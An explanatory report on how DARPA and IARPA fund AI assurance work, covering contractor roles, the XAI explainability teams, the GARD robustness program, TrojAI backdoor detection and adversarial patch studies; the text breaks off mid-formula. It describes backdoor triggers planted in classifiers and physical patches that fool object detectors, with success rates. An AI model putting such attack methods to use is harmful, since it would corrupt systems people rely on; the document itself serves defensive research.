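# Defense contractors and research firms in government AI assurance programs

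## Agencies, prime contractors and integrators

The United States government pays outside organizations to find out whether AI systems will behave as intended, including under attack and in conditions their makers did not foresee. This work is called AI assurance. Two agencies have funded much of it: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the Department of Defense, and the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

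Government AI assurance programs pay makers of missiles and aircraft, chip companies, nonprofit institutes, small research firms and universities. One worry is that contractors take money and research problems that universities would have used better, or that should have gone to groups whose main purpose is to keep advanced AI acting as people intend. A common defense is that contractors know how to get research into systems that people use. Both claims depend on which organization did what, and government contracting terms make that easy to get wrong.

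### How a program runs

The Department of Defense set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. DARPA runs no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers oversee roughly $3 billion a year and spend it mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofit organizations and federal laboratories.

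DARPA program managers have unusual freedom. They invent programs, pick the teams, may do without peer review, and can stop paying a team that misses its milestones, if the agency's leadership agrees. By contrast, a manager at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic science, generally inherits programs and must choose projects largely by peer reviewers' rankings. DARPA managers usually stay three to five years. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics fear that the agency keeps drawing on the same network of researchers because current and former managers find new managers.

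IARPA's founders modeled it on DARPA. Like DARPA's, its program managers serve limited terms, and IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM* lists test criteria and milestones among the things they must write. According to ODNI, IARPA has no operational mission and does not field technology itself, so another agency has to take up whatever a program produces.

A program is a set of contracts with a shared goal and an end date. GARD, a program on defending machine-learning systems against deception, has a typical structure. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), laid out 48 months in three phases, one of 12 months and two of 18. It divided the work into technical areas, which are separate jobs that organizations bid for. Technical Area 1 covered theory and defenses, and DARPA expected to make several awards in it. It expected to make only one award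 for Technical Area 2, a testbed for the defenses.

*The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency, gives two reasons for funding several teams in one program. When nobody knows which approach to a new technology will work, DARPA pays rival teams to try different ones, and the teams learn from each other at regular meetings. A team whose approach loses has still done its job. In other programs, the technology needs several complementary parts, so each team supplies one and an integrator puts them together.

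GARD's phases came with numerical targets. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defense. DARPA scored a defense by

(M − P) / (N − P),

which is the fraction of the lost accuracy that the defense wins back. For images the target was above 0.3 in the first phase, above 0.7 in the second and above 0.95 in the third. So if an attack cut a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, a first-phase defense had to bring it back above 34%, and a third-phase defense above 86%. A second score replaced N with B, the model's accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, to show how far the new method improved on what people already had. DARPA fixed these figures before any work had begun, so they are a record of ambition only.

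DARPA also separated the teams that built defenses from those that tested them. An organization could bid in both technical areas, but if it won an award in the first, it could not work on the second. A third party, the Government Evaluator, devised the test scenarios and ran the evaluations on the contractor's testbed. DARPA did not seek bids for that role in the call.

IARPA's program on hidden backdoors, TrojAI, divided the work similarly, but its teams competed in successive challenge rounds. It began in 2020, and IARPA added a second phase in 2022, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Teams submitted detectors, the test and evaluation team ran them on data it had kept back, and the results appeared on a public leaderboard at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After each round,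 the test and evaluation team studied when the detectors worked and when they failed.

Testing on this scale took a fourth of IARPA's budget, according to Jason Matheny, then the agency's director, in Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review* (2017). That figure is old and covers all of IARPA's subjects, but it suggests that evaluators play a large role in these programs, which a list of developers alone would miss.

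DARPA still uses both ways of arranging the tests. Govly (2026), a site that lists government solicitations, shows a DARPA program on teams of AI agents in which testing is one of three technical areas. For another program, on simulation for commanders, Govly lists government teams from two nonprofits, IDA and MITRE, as responsible for evaluation and demonstration. IARPA has moved toward faster agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules. *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) describes five programs launched in April under such agreements. They deal with circuit design, satellite data, coded language, locating videos by sound, and remote neurological assessment, and none has assurance as its stated aim.

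### Explainability, robustness and trojans

Three research problems account for most of what follows.

An AI system is explainable to the extent that people can find out why it produced a particular output, in terms that help them decide whether to rely on it. A program that labels a photograph "truck" might also mark the part of the picture that most affected the label. Users can find such an explanation convincing even when it is wrong about what the model computed, so researchers have to test explanations as well as models.

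Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone has altered the inputs to cause mistakes. The alteration may be a change to a digital image that no person would notice, or it may be physical. DARPA mentions stickers on a street sign, and Intel researchers have demonstrated a T-shirt that confuses an AI system. Resistance to random noise is a weaker property, because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that would almost never occur by chance.

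A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior hidden in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *TrojAI*, IARPA's summary sheet on the program of the same name, gives the example of a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but that an attacker has trained to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Trojan detection means examining a trained model for such behavior before deployment, usually without knowing the trigger.

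The last two problems overlap because attackers can plant a backdoor by adding doctored examples to the training data, and GARD also covered attacks of that sort. In practice, GARD teams could train and modify the model they defended, while TrojAI teams received a model that someone else had already trained.

### The two meanings of "prime"

A prime contractor is an organization that holds a contract directly with the government. It may pass part of the work and money to others through subawards. In the defense industry, "the primes" also means the few large companies that build whole weapon systems, such as Lockheed Martin, RTX, Northrop Grumman, Boeing and BAE Systems. "Defense prime" is the better term for these companies because it distinguishes the two meanings.

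IARPA lists Arm, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International as the four "prime performers" for TrojAI. A performer is any organization paid to do research in a program. Arm designs processors, ICSI is a nonprofit institute in Berkeley, Peraton sells technology services to government agencies, and SRI is a nonprofit research institute in California. None of them makes weapon systems, although in the defense industry "prime" suggests an arms manufacturer. Most of the people whom Reese and colleagues name in the performer teams work at universities, so the list of primes does not show who did the research.

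In GARD, Intel described itself as the prime contractor of a team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, meaning that Intel held the contract with DARPA. DARPA uses the term just as broadly, applying "prime" to any lead bidder in its solicitation *Bordeaux* (2026).

Sometimes both meanings of "prime" apply. In February, RTX (2026) announced that DARPA had awarded a contract for long-range X-ray imaging to BBN Technologies, a research laboratory that RTX owns. BBN is the prime contractor for that work, and its parent is a defense prime. But the people doing the work are in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and probably have more in common with researchers at SRI than with missile production workers.

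### Kinds of organization

Sorting by what an organization is for, and who stands behind it, gives six kinds.

| Kind | Examples | Main business or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory inside a defense prime | BBN, in RTX | Research contracts, chiefly for national security |
| Nonprofit research institute | SRI, ICSI | Research for government and other sponsors |
| Specialist research company | Charles River Analytics | Research and development under contract |
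| Defense prime | Lockheed Martin | Building and supporting weapon systems |
| Commercial chip firm | Intel, Arm | Selling chips or licensing designs for them |
| Government-linked laboratory | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (JHU APL), Software Engineering Institute (SEI), the centers that MITRE runs | Long-term technical work for a government sponsor |

"Raytheon BBN" in papers on DARPA's explainable AI program and "RTX BBN" in this year's announcements are the same laboratory. BBN dates from 1948, and in 2017 Intelligence Community News described it as a wholly owned subsidiary of Raytheon. Raytheon has since become part of RTX, which now uses the name "Raytheon" for one of its three businesses and lists BBN separately from all three. The TrojAI final report likewise still has a section under the name Perspecta, a company Peraton bought in 2021.

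Government-linked laboratories work under special rules. Some are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which private organizations operate for a sponsoring agency. Gallo (2026) counts 41 of them in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. An FFRDC may see sensitive government data and companies' proprietary data that an ordinary contractor could not. In return, it must be free of organizational conflicts of interest and may not use that access to compete with companies for federal research contracts. The SEI at Carnegie Mellon University is an FFRDC.

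The ban on competing does not extend to the parent organization, so Carnegie Mellon's professors can bid for the kind of work that the SEI might be asked to judge. Individual programs may have their own conflict rules, however.

JHU APL belongs to a related class, the university-affiliated research centers. Gallo counts 15 of them. Each is part of a university and includes education in its mission. A part of the Defense Department sponsors each center, typically with more than $6 million a year in noncompetitive funding. These centers have more freedom than FFRDCs to bid for other work.

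### Four roles

The kind of organization does not settle what it does in a program. For that, four roles are useful.

A **developer** builds the method under test, such as a defense, a detector or a way of generating explanations. An **evaluator** sets the tests and scores the results. A **platform owner** controls the aircraft, vehicle or software product in which the method would run, and so has a large say in whether it runs there. A **tool maintainer** fixes faults in the software after its first release and keeps it working as the software around it changes.

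One organization can hold several roles. A defense prime that develops a method and tries it on its own aircraft is both developer and platform owner, which makes access easier and independent testing more important. A program can also leave a role unfilled. DARPA called GARD basic research and excluded military systems and datasets from it, so at the outset the program did not need a platform owner. The testbed contractor had to maintain a library of published attacks and the program's defenses, but final delivery was due in month 48, and maintenance after that would need other funding or volunteers.

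Integration, the work of combining parts made by several organizations into one working system, can belong to more than one of these roles. GARD's testbed contractor was an evaluator, but it also did integration because it had to make many teams' defenses run alongside a common set of attacks and data. On an aircraft, the platform owner or a company it trusts usually does this work. Skill at integrating a testbed is weak evidence of skill at integrating systems on an aircraft, where safety approvals and access to the vehicle can matter more than the code.

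### Two hard cases

SRI was a developer in TrojAI. Stanford University founded it in 1946 and separated from it in 1970. It has no shareholders, which makes it more like a university than like Lockheed Martin, but it lives largely on research contracts, as Charles River Analytics does. The breakdown of DARPA's spending that the Congressional Research Service uses lists "other nonprofits" separately from industry and universities, so the "industry" share presumably excludes SRI. SRI can still win awards that professors compete for, so its source of income seems a better test than its tax status when assessing whether contractors crowd out academic researchers. By that test, SRI is a research contractor.

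Someone quickly counting TrojAI's participants might list JHU APL as a university, because it is legally part of Johns Hopkins University. But it worked on the program as an evaluator, alongside NIST, the SEI and Sandia National Laboratories, and did not compete with academic groups for the developer awards. Counting it with those groups would overstate how much of the program's development money universities won.

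DARPA has been drawing this line more firmly. In *Bordeaux*, a classified program on AI and cybersecurity, it "strongly discouraged" university-affiliated centers and FFRDCs from bidding as technical performers, and invited those interested to ask about joining the government's team. (DARPA had suspended the solicitation as of June 5 over a "system discrepancy", according to G2Xchange's *Bordeaux Program Solicitation* (2026).) Awards by exception are still possible, however, and in a notice for another 2026 effort, AI Forge, DARPA asked universities to name any university-affiliated centers that give them engineering capacity for large-scale AI research. In that role, a laboratory like JHU APL would again be helping the developers.

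Evaluators also do their own research. The test teams' analysis of detectors and models fills more than 200 pages of the TrojAI final report, well over half of its main text. So JHU APL counts here as a government-linked laboratory, and its role has to be checked for each program.

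## What companies did in DARPA's explainable AI program

DARPA's explainable AI program, XAI, ran from May 2017 to 2021. David Gunning created it and managed it until 2019. DARPA wanted the program to help people who depend on AI systems but aren't AI specialists, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which flagged videos to pursue, or an operator deciding which missions to give a drone. Gunning and Aha wrote in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that such users should be able to understand a system's decisions and "appropriately" trust it. By that standard, a rise in trust is not a good result by itself, because an explanation that persuades people to trust a bad system has failed.

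### The eleven teams

DARPA picked eleven teams to build explainable systems. Universities led seven of them. BBN, SRI, Charles River Analytics and PARC, a California laboratory that Xerox then owned, led the other four. A separate team under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) worked on the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

The teams worked in two areas. In data analytics, a model classifies images, video or text, or answers questions about them. In autonomy, an agent chooses actions, usually after reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for a reward. Gunning, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, sorts the teams by area:

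| Lead | Kind of lead | Source of the explanations | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | University | Deep networks that justify their answers | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Specialist research company | Causal models of a trained system | Both |
| UCLA | University | Structured graphs of scenes and tasks | Both |
| Oregon State | University | Programs with learned choice points | Autonomy |
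| PARC | Corporate laboratory | Cognitive models of a drone controller | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon | University | Explainable reinforcement learning | Autonomy |
| SRI | Nonprofit research institute | Attention maps, with text | Analytics |
| BBN | Laboratory inside a defense prime | Named neurons, heat maps, past cases | Analytics |
| UT Dallas | University | Probabilistic logic | Analytics |
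| Texas A&M | University | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Analytics |
| Rutgers | University | Well-chosen training examples | Analytics |

The other four leads all had university partners. PARC's included Carnegie Mellon, which also led its own team. Berkeley's team included the research company Kitware.

DARPA foresaw three ways to make a model explainable without losing much accuracy. A team could build a deep network that produces explanations along with its answers, choose a type of model whose structure people can follow, or fit a simpler model to the behavior of a finished network. BBN and SRI mostly took the first approach, while Charles River took the third.

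### CAMEL: causal models of a trained system

Charles River Analytics called its project Causal Models to Explain Learning, or CAMEL. Its partners were Brown University, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the human-factors firm Roth Cognitive Engineering. The company valued the four-year contract at close to $8 million.

CAMEL is based on the idea that explaining a decision means saying what would have had to be different for it to change. A map of influential pixels does not show this in terms that people use, so the team built a second, causal model with variables that a person might mention, and used it to answer what-if questions about the original model.

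Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, tried this on image classifiers, including one that detects pedestrians. To find the variables, they first trained an autoencoder, a small network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, at three or four layers of the classifier. The training penalized the autoencoder for reconstructing the layer's activity badly, for changing the classifier's final output, and for producing features that were too dense or too patchy for a person to interpret. Changing the output was penalized far more than poor reconstruction, so the autoencoder could distort the layer's activity slightly if that gave clearer features.

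Next, they altered these features, recorded how the classifier responded, and fitted a Bayesian network, which is a graph of what influences what, with probabilities attached. Neurons in a layer vary together, so altering a single neuron instead may produce a pattern that no photograph would cause.

Finally, they measured how much each feature mattered:

Effect of x on y = P(y | do(x), Z) − P(y | Z).

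Here do(x) means setting x to a value instead of just observing it, and Z is everything else known that x doesn't influence. If switching off a "head" feature lowers the probability of the output "pedestrian" from 0.9 to 0.4, the effect is −0.5. Averaging the effect over the values x might have taken gives the expected effect of x.

The mathematics does not guarantee that a feature means anything to a person. Harradon and colleagues chose the penalty weights by adjusting them by factors of ten until the output seemed reasonable. *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) reports a first test of whether users benefited, in which 22 people did a pedestrian classification task. Those with CAMEL's explanations trusted and accepted the system more, but they were no better at predicting what it would do. Charles River Analytics' web page on the project,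 *CAMEL*, mentions only the gains.

### An agent with nothing to explain

The CAMEL team next studied an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player travels along a grid of lines, filling them in and dodging enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and seemed to have tactics, such as heading straight for an enemy and turning away at the last moment. But the team could not get sensible explanations of its moves, and after a lot of debugging they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent.

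*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes tests in which the researchers changed a game by removing enemies, filling in lines beforehand and moving the player to other parts of the board. The score dropped sharply each time. The agent had memorized good moves for the situations it met in training, so its moves had no general reason behind them. The paper compares the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and cannot say what he would have done in a different scene.

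For assurance, finding this fault was arguably more useful than a good explanation would have been. Ordinary scoring had missed it, but small changes to the game exposed it. The team then tried other learning algorithms and found that all were prone to the same weakness, to varying degrees. In CoinRun, a game with many variants, they trained agents on 10,000 variants and tested them on new ones. Agents trained with DQN, the algorithm from the Amidar work, coped with 80% of the new variants, and those trained with another algorithm, PPO, coped with 90%.

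Users can learn when to distrust an agent even when its individual moves have no good explanation. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) built an interface for an agent that plays the video game Amidar. The interface tracked how inaccurate the agent's estimates of its future score were and how far the current screen was from anything in its training data. It also showed how the agent would perform if someone added a line, filled one in or moved the player.

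Eighteen people took part in the test, some with this interface and some without. On a five-point scale, average acceptance was 4.02 with explanations and 2.67 without, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Average trust was 3.32 with explanations and 2.60 without. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058), although the paper's abstract calls it significant. Explanations made little difference when participants used still frames of the game to predict how well the agents would do. The comparison was also uneven, because the group with explanations had about 15 minutes of training and the other group had less than five.

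### Planted faults in StarCraft II

CAMEL's final study used StarCraft II, a strategy game. A first scenario was too complex for newcomers to AI to learn the agent's habits in the hour or so they would have. In the team's custom map, two squads of five marines defend a base, and the player can hand one squad to an AI agent. The researchers planted faults that made the agent do badly in about a third of the attacks. For example, if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the agent would stop shooting and walk toward the enemy.

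The causal model for this game used variables such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in the program's public toolkit, reports that the model was over 99% accurate on held-out data after training on several hundred episodes of play. To explain an action, the software looks for changes in the variables that would have led to a different action. For example, it might report that the agent would have moved to another square if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

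Participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II. They played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent after studying CAMEL's explanations of recorded games. With explanations, they understood the agent better and scored higher. They learned when to leave it switched off, and often lured enemies away from the area that triggered a fault. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement without explanations, but they leave the full figures to another publication.

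This is the best evidence for CAMEL, because it concerns what people did with the agent and not just how they felt about it. But the test favored CAMEL, because the planted faults depended on position, health and the number of units, the sort of variables its causal model used. An accidental fault might not fit any set of variables chosen in advance. Participants also had a lot of help from an experimenter, who took them through the interface and had them read explanations aloud. Even so, some rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way, and others described the agent as "scared of the big enemies".

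Druce and colleagues also had no general method for automatically choosing which of the changes that would have altered the agent's action to show the user. Better causal models would not solve this problem. There are usually many such changes, and the user has time for only a few. When flowers die because nobody watered them, people make a similar choice by blaming the gardener and not the Queen of England, although she could have watered them too.

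The project team expected people to study CAMEL's explanations after a mission because the agents were too complex to explain in real time. In Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, project leader Jeff Druce describes commanders using CAMEL while they train with an AI system.

### EQUAS: question answering with explanations

BBN's project, the Explainable Question Answering System (EQUAS), dealt mainly with visual question answering, in which a model gives a short answer to a question about a picture. BBN's partners were Georgia Tech, MIT and the University of Texas at Austin.

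Gunning and Aha describe the original design, in which users could move between four kinds of explanation. The researchers matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the software could turn neural activity into a sentence like "This object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars." Heat maps marked the parts of the picture that most influenced the answer. The system also retrieved similar cases from the training data and gave reasons for ruling out other answers.

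Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) found in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* that displaying explanations like these helped people estimate how competent a system was, but only slightly helped them predict whether it would get a particular question right.

One of their experiments tested an explanation of a model's overall behavior. The researchers studied the results of a model that answers questions about pictures and wrote simple rules describing when it is right. For instance, it is almost always right when the answer is a sport, an animal or a location, and almost always wrong when it has to read letters or numbers. About 200 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, then looked at pictures and questions and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Workers who had the rules were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 61.4% for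 those who didn't. The difference was statistically significant but small, even though people who had studied the model closely wrote the rules. Both groups were told after each prediction whether they were right, so the group without the rules could have worked out some of them.

Explanations worked better for teaching people about birds than for teaching them about the model. The software compared photographs of two species and found a small region in each that, if swapped, would push the model toward the other species. This showed learners which details to compare. Learners who had seen these pairs later identified 78.8% of new birds correctly, compared with 74.3% of those shown heat maps and 71.1% of those given no explanations.

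BBN's team eventually decided that people should be able to change what the system does by editing its explanation. Their early tests of this kind of involvement gave mixed results. In one, a navigation model proposed five routes for carrying out an instruction, and people picked the one that seemed to follow it best. This raised the score for following instructions from 60.2% to 69.0%, although perfect choices would have raised it to 84.6%. In another, an image detector had only one example to learn from, and people tried to correct it by choosing which feature should count against a match. They chose a helpful feature 38% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, but their mistakes did so much damage that the detector hardly improved on average.

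### SRI's attention maps and guessing game

SRI worked on visual question answering too, with the University of Toronto, the University of Guelph and UC San Diego. Its models encode the picture as a grid and the question as a list of numbers. An attention layer gives each part of the picture a weight that depends on the question, and the model uses the weighted picture to choose among about 3,000 possible answers. SRI displayed the weights as a heat map, which shows one real step in the calculation, but users still have to guess why those parts of the picture led the model to its answer.

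Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model's explanations help people in a guessing game in *Can You Explain That?*. The model secretly picks one of five similar-looking pictures, and the player asks it questions to find out which. Some of the answers are wrong, so the player has to work out which ones to believe. Sixty-nine Mechanical Turk workers played 1,469 games. Most of them alternated between sessions with and without explanations, and a control group never saw any.

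Players who sometimes had explanations won 69.3% of games with them and 64.3% without. Heat maps alone had no significant effect. The most useful aid was a list of the model's answers to five related questions. Players won 71.5% of games with this list and 64.5% without it. They could check whether the answers were consistent with each other without knowing how the model worked internally. Wrong explanations did harm, perhaps because they led players to doubt correct answers. But when most of the model's answers were wrong, even a few correct explanations helped.

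Heat maps appeared more helpful in a later study. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA* (Alipour, Ray and colleagues, 2020), people watched a model answer questions about actions, attributes, objects and counting, and ranked how good it was at each. Each group had ten people, and each person saw 100 examples. For SRI's newer model, SOBERT, the correlation between the users' ranking and the true one reached 0.921 with heat maps and 0.611 without. For an older model, the figures were 0.805 and 0.757. The size of the gain is uncertain because the groups were so small and there were only four categories to rank.

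The two SRI studies are compatible if heat maps help people learn what a model is generally good at, but not whether to believe a particular answer. BBN's team found much the same. Heat maps would then be more useful to someone deciding which jobs to give a system than to an analyst judging one doubtful answer.

Other kinds of examples may help more with prediction. *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits* (2021), another XAI-funded study, found that people predicted a question-answering model's performance better after seeing altered versions of a picture than after seeing random examples.

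### What the program's managers concluded

DARPA had planned for each team in the second phase to test its system on one of two common problems that the evaluator would define, which would have made the teams easier to compare. The managers dropped this plan because they thought they would learn more from a wide range of problems. The Naval Research Laboratory's team instead developed a system for scoring the user studies on elements such as the task, participants, hypothesis and analysis. The scores could show whether a study was well designed, but not which team had the best explanations.

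About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 through the experiment, for example in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked on their own, many through services like Mechanical Turk. The large total does not make up for small numbers in particular studies, such as the 18 people who watched Amidar.

IHMC's team was responsible for summarizing psychological theories of explanation, turning them into a computational model, and checking that model against the developers' results. The computational model proved too ambitious, so the team instead produced descriptive models of how an explanation might change a user's understanding, and how that might affect performance and trust. These helped the developers design their experiments. The developers still needed user studies to measure the effect of an explanation, which a working computational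 model might have let them estimate without recruiting anyone.

The managers also concluded that the most effective teams combined computer science with human-computer interaction or experimental psychology. This finding is about expertise and does not show that mixing companies with universities helps.

The program's managers found evidence that explanations can improve accuracy, although DARPA had expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Some of that evidence came from EQUAS. For 6% of the training images, researchers on that team collected human judgments about which parts of the picture mattered, then trained a model to rely on the same parts. On a test that penalizes guessing from the wording of the question, it scored 46.7%, compared with 41.2% for an earlier method with the same underlying model.

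### Company-led and university-led work

Without common tests, nobody can say whether company-led or university-led teams produced better explanations, but their published results look similar. Oregon State researchers explained a game-playing agent with heat maps and with bar charts of the rewards it expected. Only the two together significantly improved people's understanding of the agent, but the combination was mentally demanding, and in some situations people who saw both predicted the agent's next action worse than everyone else. Berkeley's team found that letting users give a system advice increased their trust more than explanations alone, which resembles BBN's shift toward editing.

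A clearer difference is who did the work inside each company-led team. Of the 17 people who wrote the EQUAS retrospective, seven were at BBN and nine at universities. Four of its seven strands of research had already appeared in separate papers, with lead authors from the partner universities. One is an MIT method for rewriting a rule inside an image generator, for example so that it draws trees growing from the top of every tower. In this case, counting team leads would credit BBN with a lot of university research.

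Charles River and SRI did research as well as managing contracts. Charles River's staff wrote the 2018 paper on causal models and the Amidar trust study, and SRI's staff wrote the paper on the guessing game.

Universities in company-led teams were also free to publish awkward results. David Jensen of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who worked on CAMEL, and two colleagues examined what researchers had inferred from heat maps of Atari-playing agents and tested some of those inferences by altering the games. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) concluded that such maps can suggest ideas about an agent but should not count as explanations. The experiments did not cover visual question answering, but the warning applies to any heat map that nobody has checked by experiment.

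The teams also used each other's products. BBN's partners in Texas tested their method on VQA-X, a dataset from Berkeley's work that pairs questions with human explanations. XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* lists VQA-X in the program's toolkit, alongside BBN's image detector and SRI's SOBERT. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*, part of the toolkit now belongs to a Defense Department testing program.

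### Later research

CAMEL's methods have had some direct influence. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021), for example, cites the 2018 paper. But other researchers had similar ideas at the time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) builds a causal model while the agent is learning and uses it to explain why the agent took one action and not another. Its explanations did better than two alternatives.

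Research on this approach continues, but its difficulties remain. *CausalXRL*, published in October 2026, fits a causal model to a finished agent, as CAMEL did. The method worked in four standard test environments, but the study with experts was too small for statistical comparisons, and handling hundreds of variables remains hard. The planned next step is to let experts edit the causal graph and see how the agent's behavior would change, which is close to what BBN's team proposed in 2021.

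CAMEL also has a parallel in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a trained network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes that a simple causal model faithfully describes a complicated network when, roughly, intervening on the model has the same results as making the matching change in the network. Harradon and colleagues had set a similar requirement for changes to the input. This similarity does not show that CAMEL influenced the later theory, since both use older ideas about causation.

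Tests on users have continued, and some separate trust from understanding more carefully than CAMEL's first studies did. For *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, and planned separate measures of trust and of whether people could identify the cause of an agent's failure. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), 160 people judged a visual question answering system that gave wrong answers when it received pictures without color. Half of them also saw the system's explanations, which did not help people notice the weakness and generally made the system seem more competent than it was.

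## From open robustness research to battlefield red teams

DARPA's explainability program mostly studied accidental failures, but two of its other programs deal with deliberate attacks on AI models. GARD, which followed a 2019 call for proposals, looked for defenses and released its tools for free. SABER, which DARPA solicited in 2025, sends a team into the field to attack AI-controlled vehicles, and most of its findings may never be made public.

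### GARD's search for general defenses

By 2019 researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defenses, but most of the defenses worked only against particular attacks. Adversarial training was a promising general method, in which developers attack a model while training it so that it learns to answer correctly despite the attacks. DARPA saw two problems with it. It was slow, and it protected a model only against the kind of change the developers had chosen to measure. For instance, a model that can withstand tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a bright sticker in one corner.

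DARPA ruled out work aimed only at specific attacks. It asked developers for theory about what makes models vulnerable, defenses against broad classes of attack, or both. Defense teams had to protect models that process still images, as well as models that process either sound or video. They had to consider attackers ranging from those who know everything about a model to those who know little about it and can't send it test inputs.

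Defenses for sound and video seem to have been particularly weak. By the third phase, DARPA wanted a new defense to recover more than 100 times as much lost accuracy as an existing one, compared with three times as much for images. A perfect defense recovers 100% of the lost accuracy, so the target could be met only if existing methods recovered about 1% or less.

Intel and Georgia Tech worked on object detection, in which a model finds and labels the things in a picture. Intel described their approach as using coherence in space, time and meaning. The objects in a real scene normally fit together, so a bus that became a bird for one frame of a video would be a sign of tampering. An attacker would then have to fool the detector while keeping the rest of the scene plausible.

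GARD's teams worked with published attacks, which the testbed team could adapt to a particular scenario. DARPA did not let the teams invent new attacks to advance their research, though real attackers can invent their own.

### What the evaluation tools do

The other half of GARD was a group that built testing tools. DARPA's *GARD* lists the group's members as the research contractor Two Six Technologies, IBM, Google Research, the nonprofit MITRE and the University of Chicago.

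Their main products include Armory, a testbed, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks, defenses and ways to measure them. A researcher gives Armory a model and a defense, chooses a scenario, and gets a test that other people can repeat or alter. Armory takes most of its attacks from the toolbox. The toolbox already existed as an IBM project, and GARD "made it better", program manager Bruce Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). A later version of the testbed, *Armory-library*, is meant for general users of machine learning.

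Google Research added a collection of defenses that it knew were broken. Each represents a common idea, and researchers practice by working out why it fails. Draper, quoted by DARPA (2021), said the point was to teach people to evaluate their own work. Researchers often believed that a defense would work against many attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it.

At MITRE, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) made APRICOT, a dataset of 1,011 photographs for testing defenses against physical attacks. They designed 60 patterned patches, each meant to make one of three object detectors report something that was not there, such as a cat or a suitcase. Twenty volunteers used phones to photograph the printed patches in public places, indoors and outdoors.

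The team also inserted the same patches into pictures digitally, which let them compare the two kinds of attack. The table gives the share of pictures in which the detector targeted by a patch reported the object the attacker intended.

| Detector | Patch inserted digitally | Patch printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% |

Patch size may explain some of the drop in effectiveness from digital to printed patches. Larger patches worked better, and Braunegg and colleagues inserted the digital ones at scales of 5% to 25% of the image, while a printed patch typically filled about 2% of the photograph. Still, anyone who saw only the digital results would have overestimated how well the printed patches worked.

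Causing any error at all was much easier than causing a chosen one. Faster R-CNN reported a nonexistent object at the patch in 89% of the digital pictures and 43% of the photographs. But in the digital tests, detectors often mistook round patches for doughnuts and square ones for kites, so the patch's shape probably contributed more than its pattern to some of these errors.

### Testing one defense

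*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021), from Johns Hopkins University and the University of Maryland, shows how researchers use these tools. The defense is designed to protect object detectors from patches by finding the patch and blacking it out before the image reaches the detector.

The researchers began with ordinary detectors, one trained on everyday photographs and another, supplied with Armory, trained on overhead images. For each of 1,000 test pictures per dataset, they placed a square patch at a random position and adjusted its colors over 200 steps to maximize the detector's errors. They repeated the test three times with different positions.

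The defense has two parts. The first is a small network, the segmenter, which marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. Liu and colleagues trained it on 55,000 attacked pictures for each dataset, and then on patches designed to fool the segmenter itself. The second part corrects the segmenter's mistakes by assuming the patch is square. It blacks out every square that roughly matches the marked pixels, since any one could be the real patch.

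This comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be the set of pixels in the true patch, which is s pixels wide, and M′ the set that the segmenter marks. If

(number of pixels on which M and M′ differ) / s² ≤ γ,

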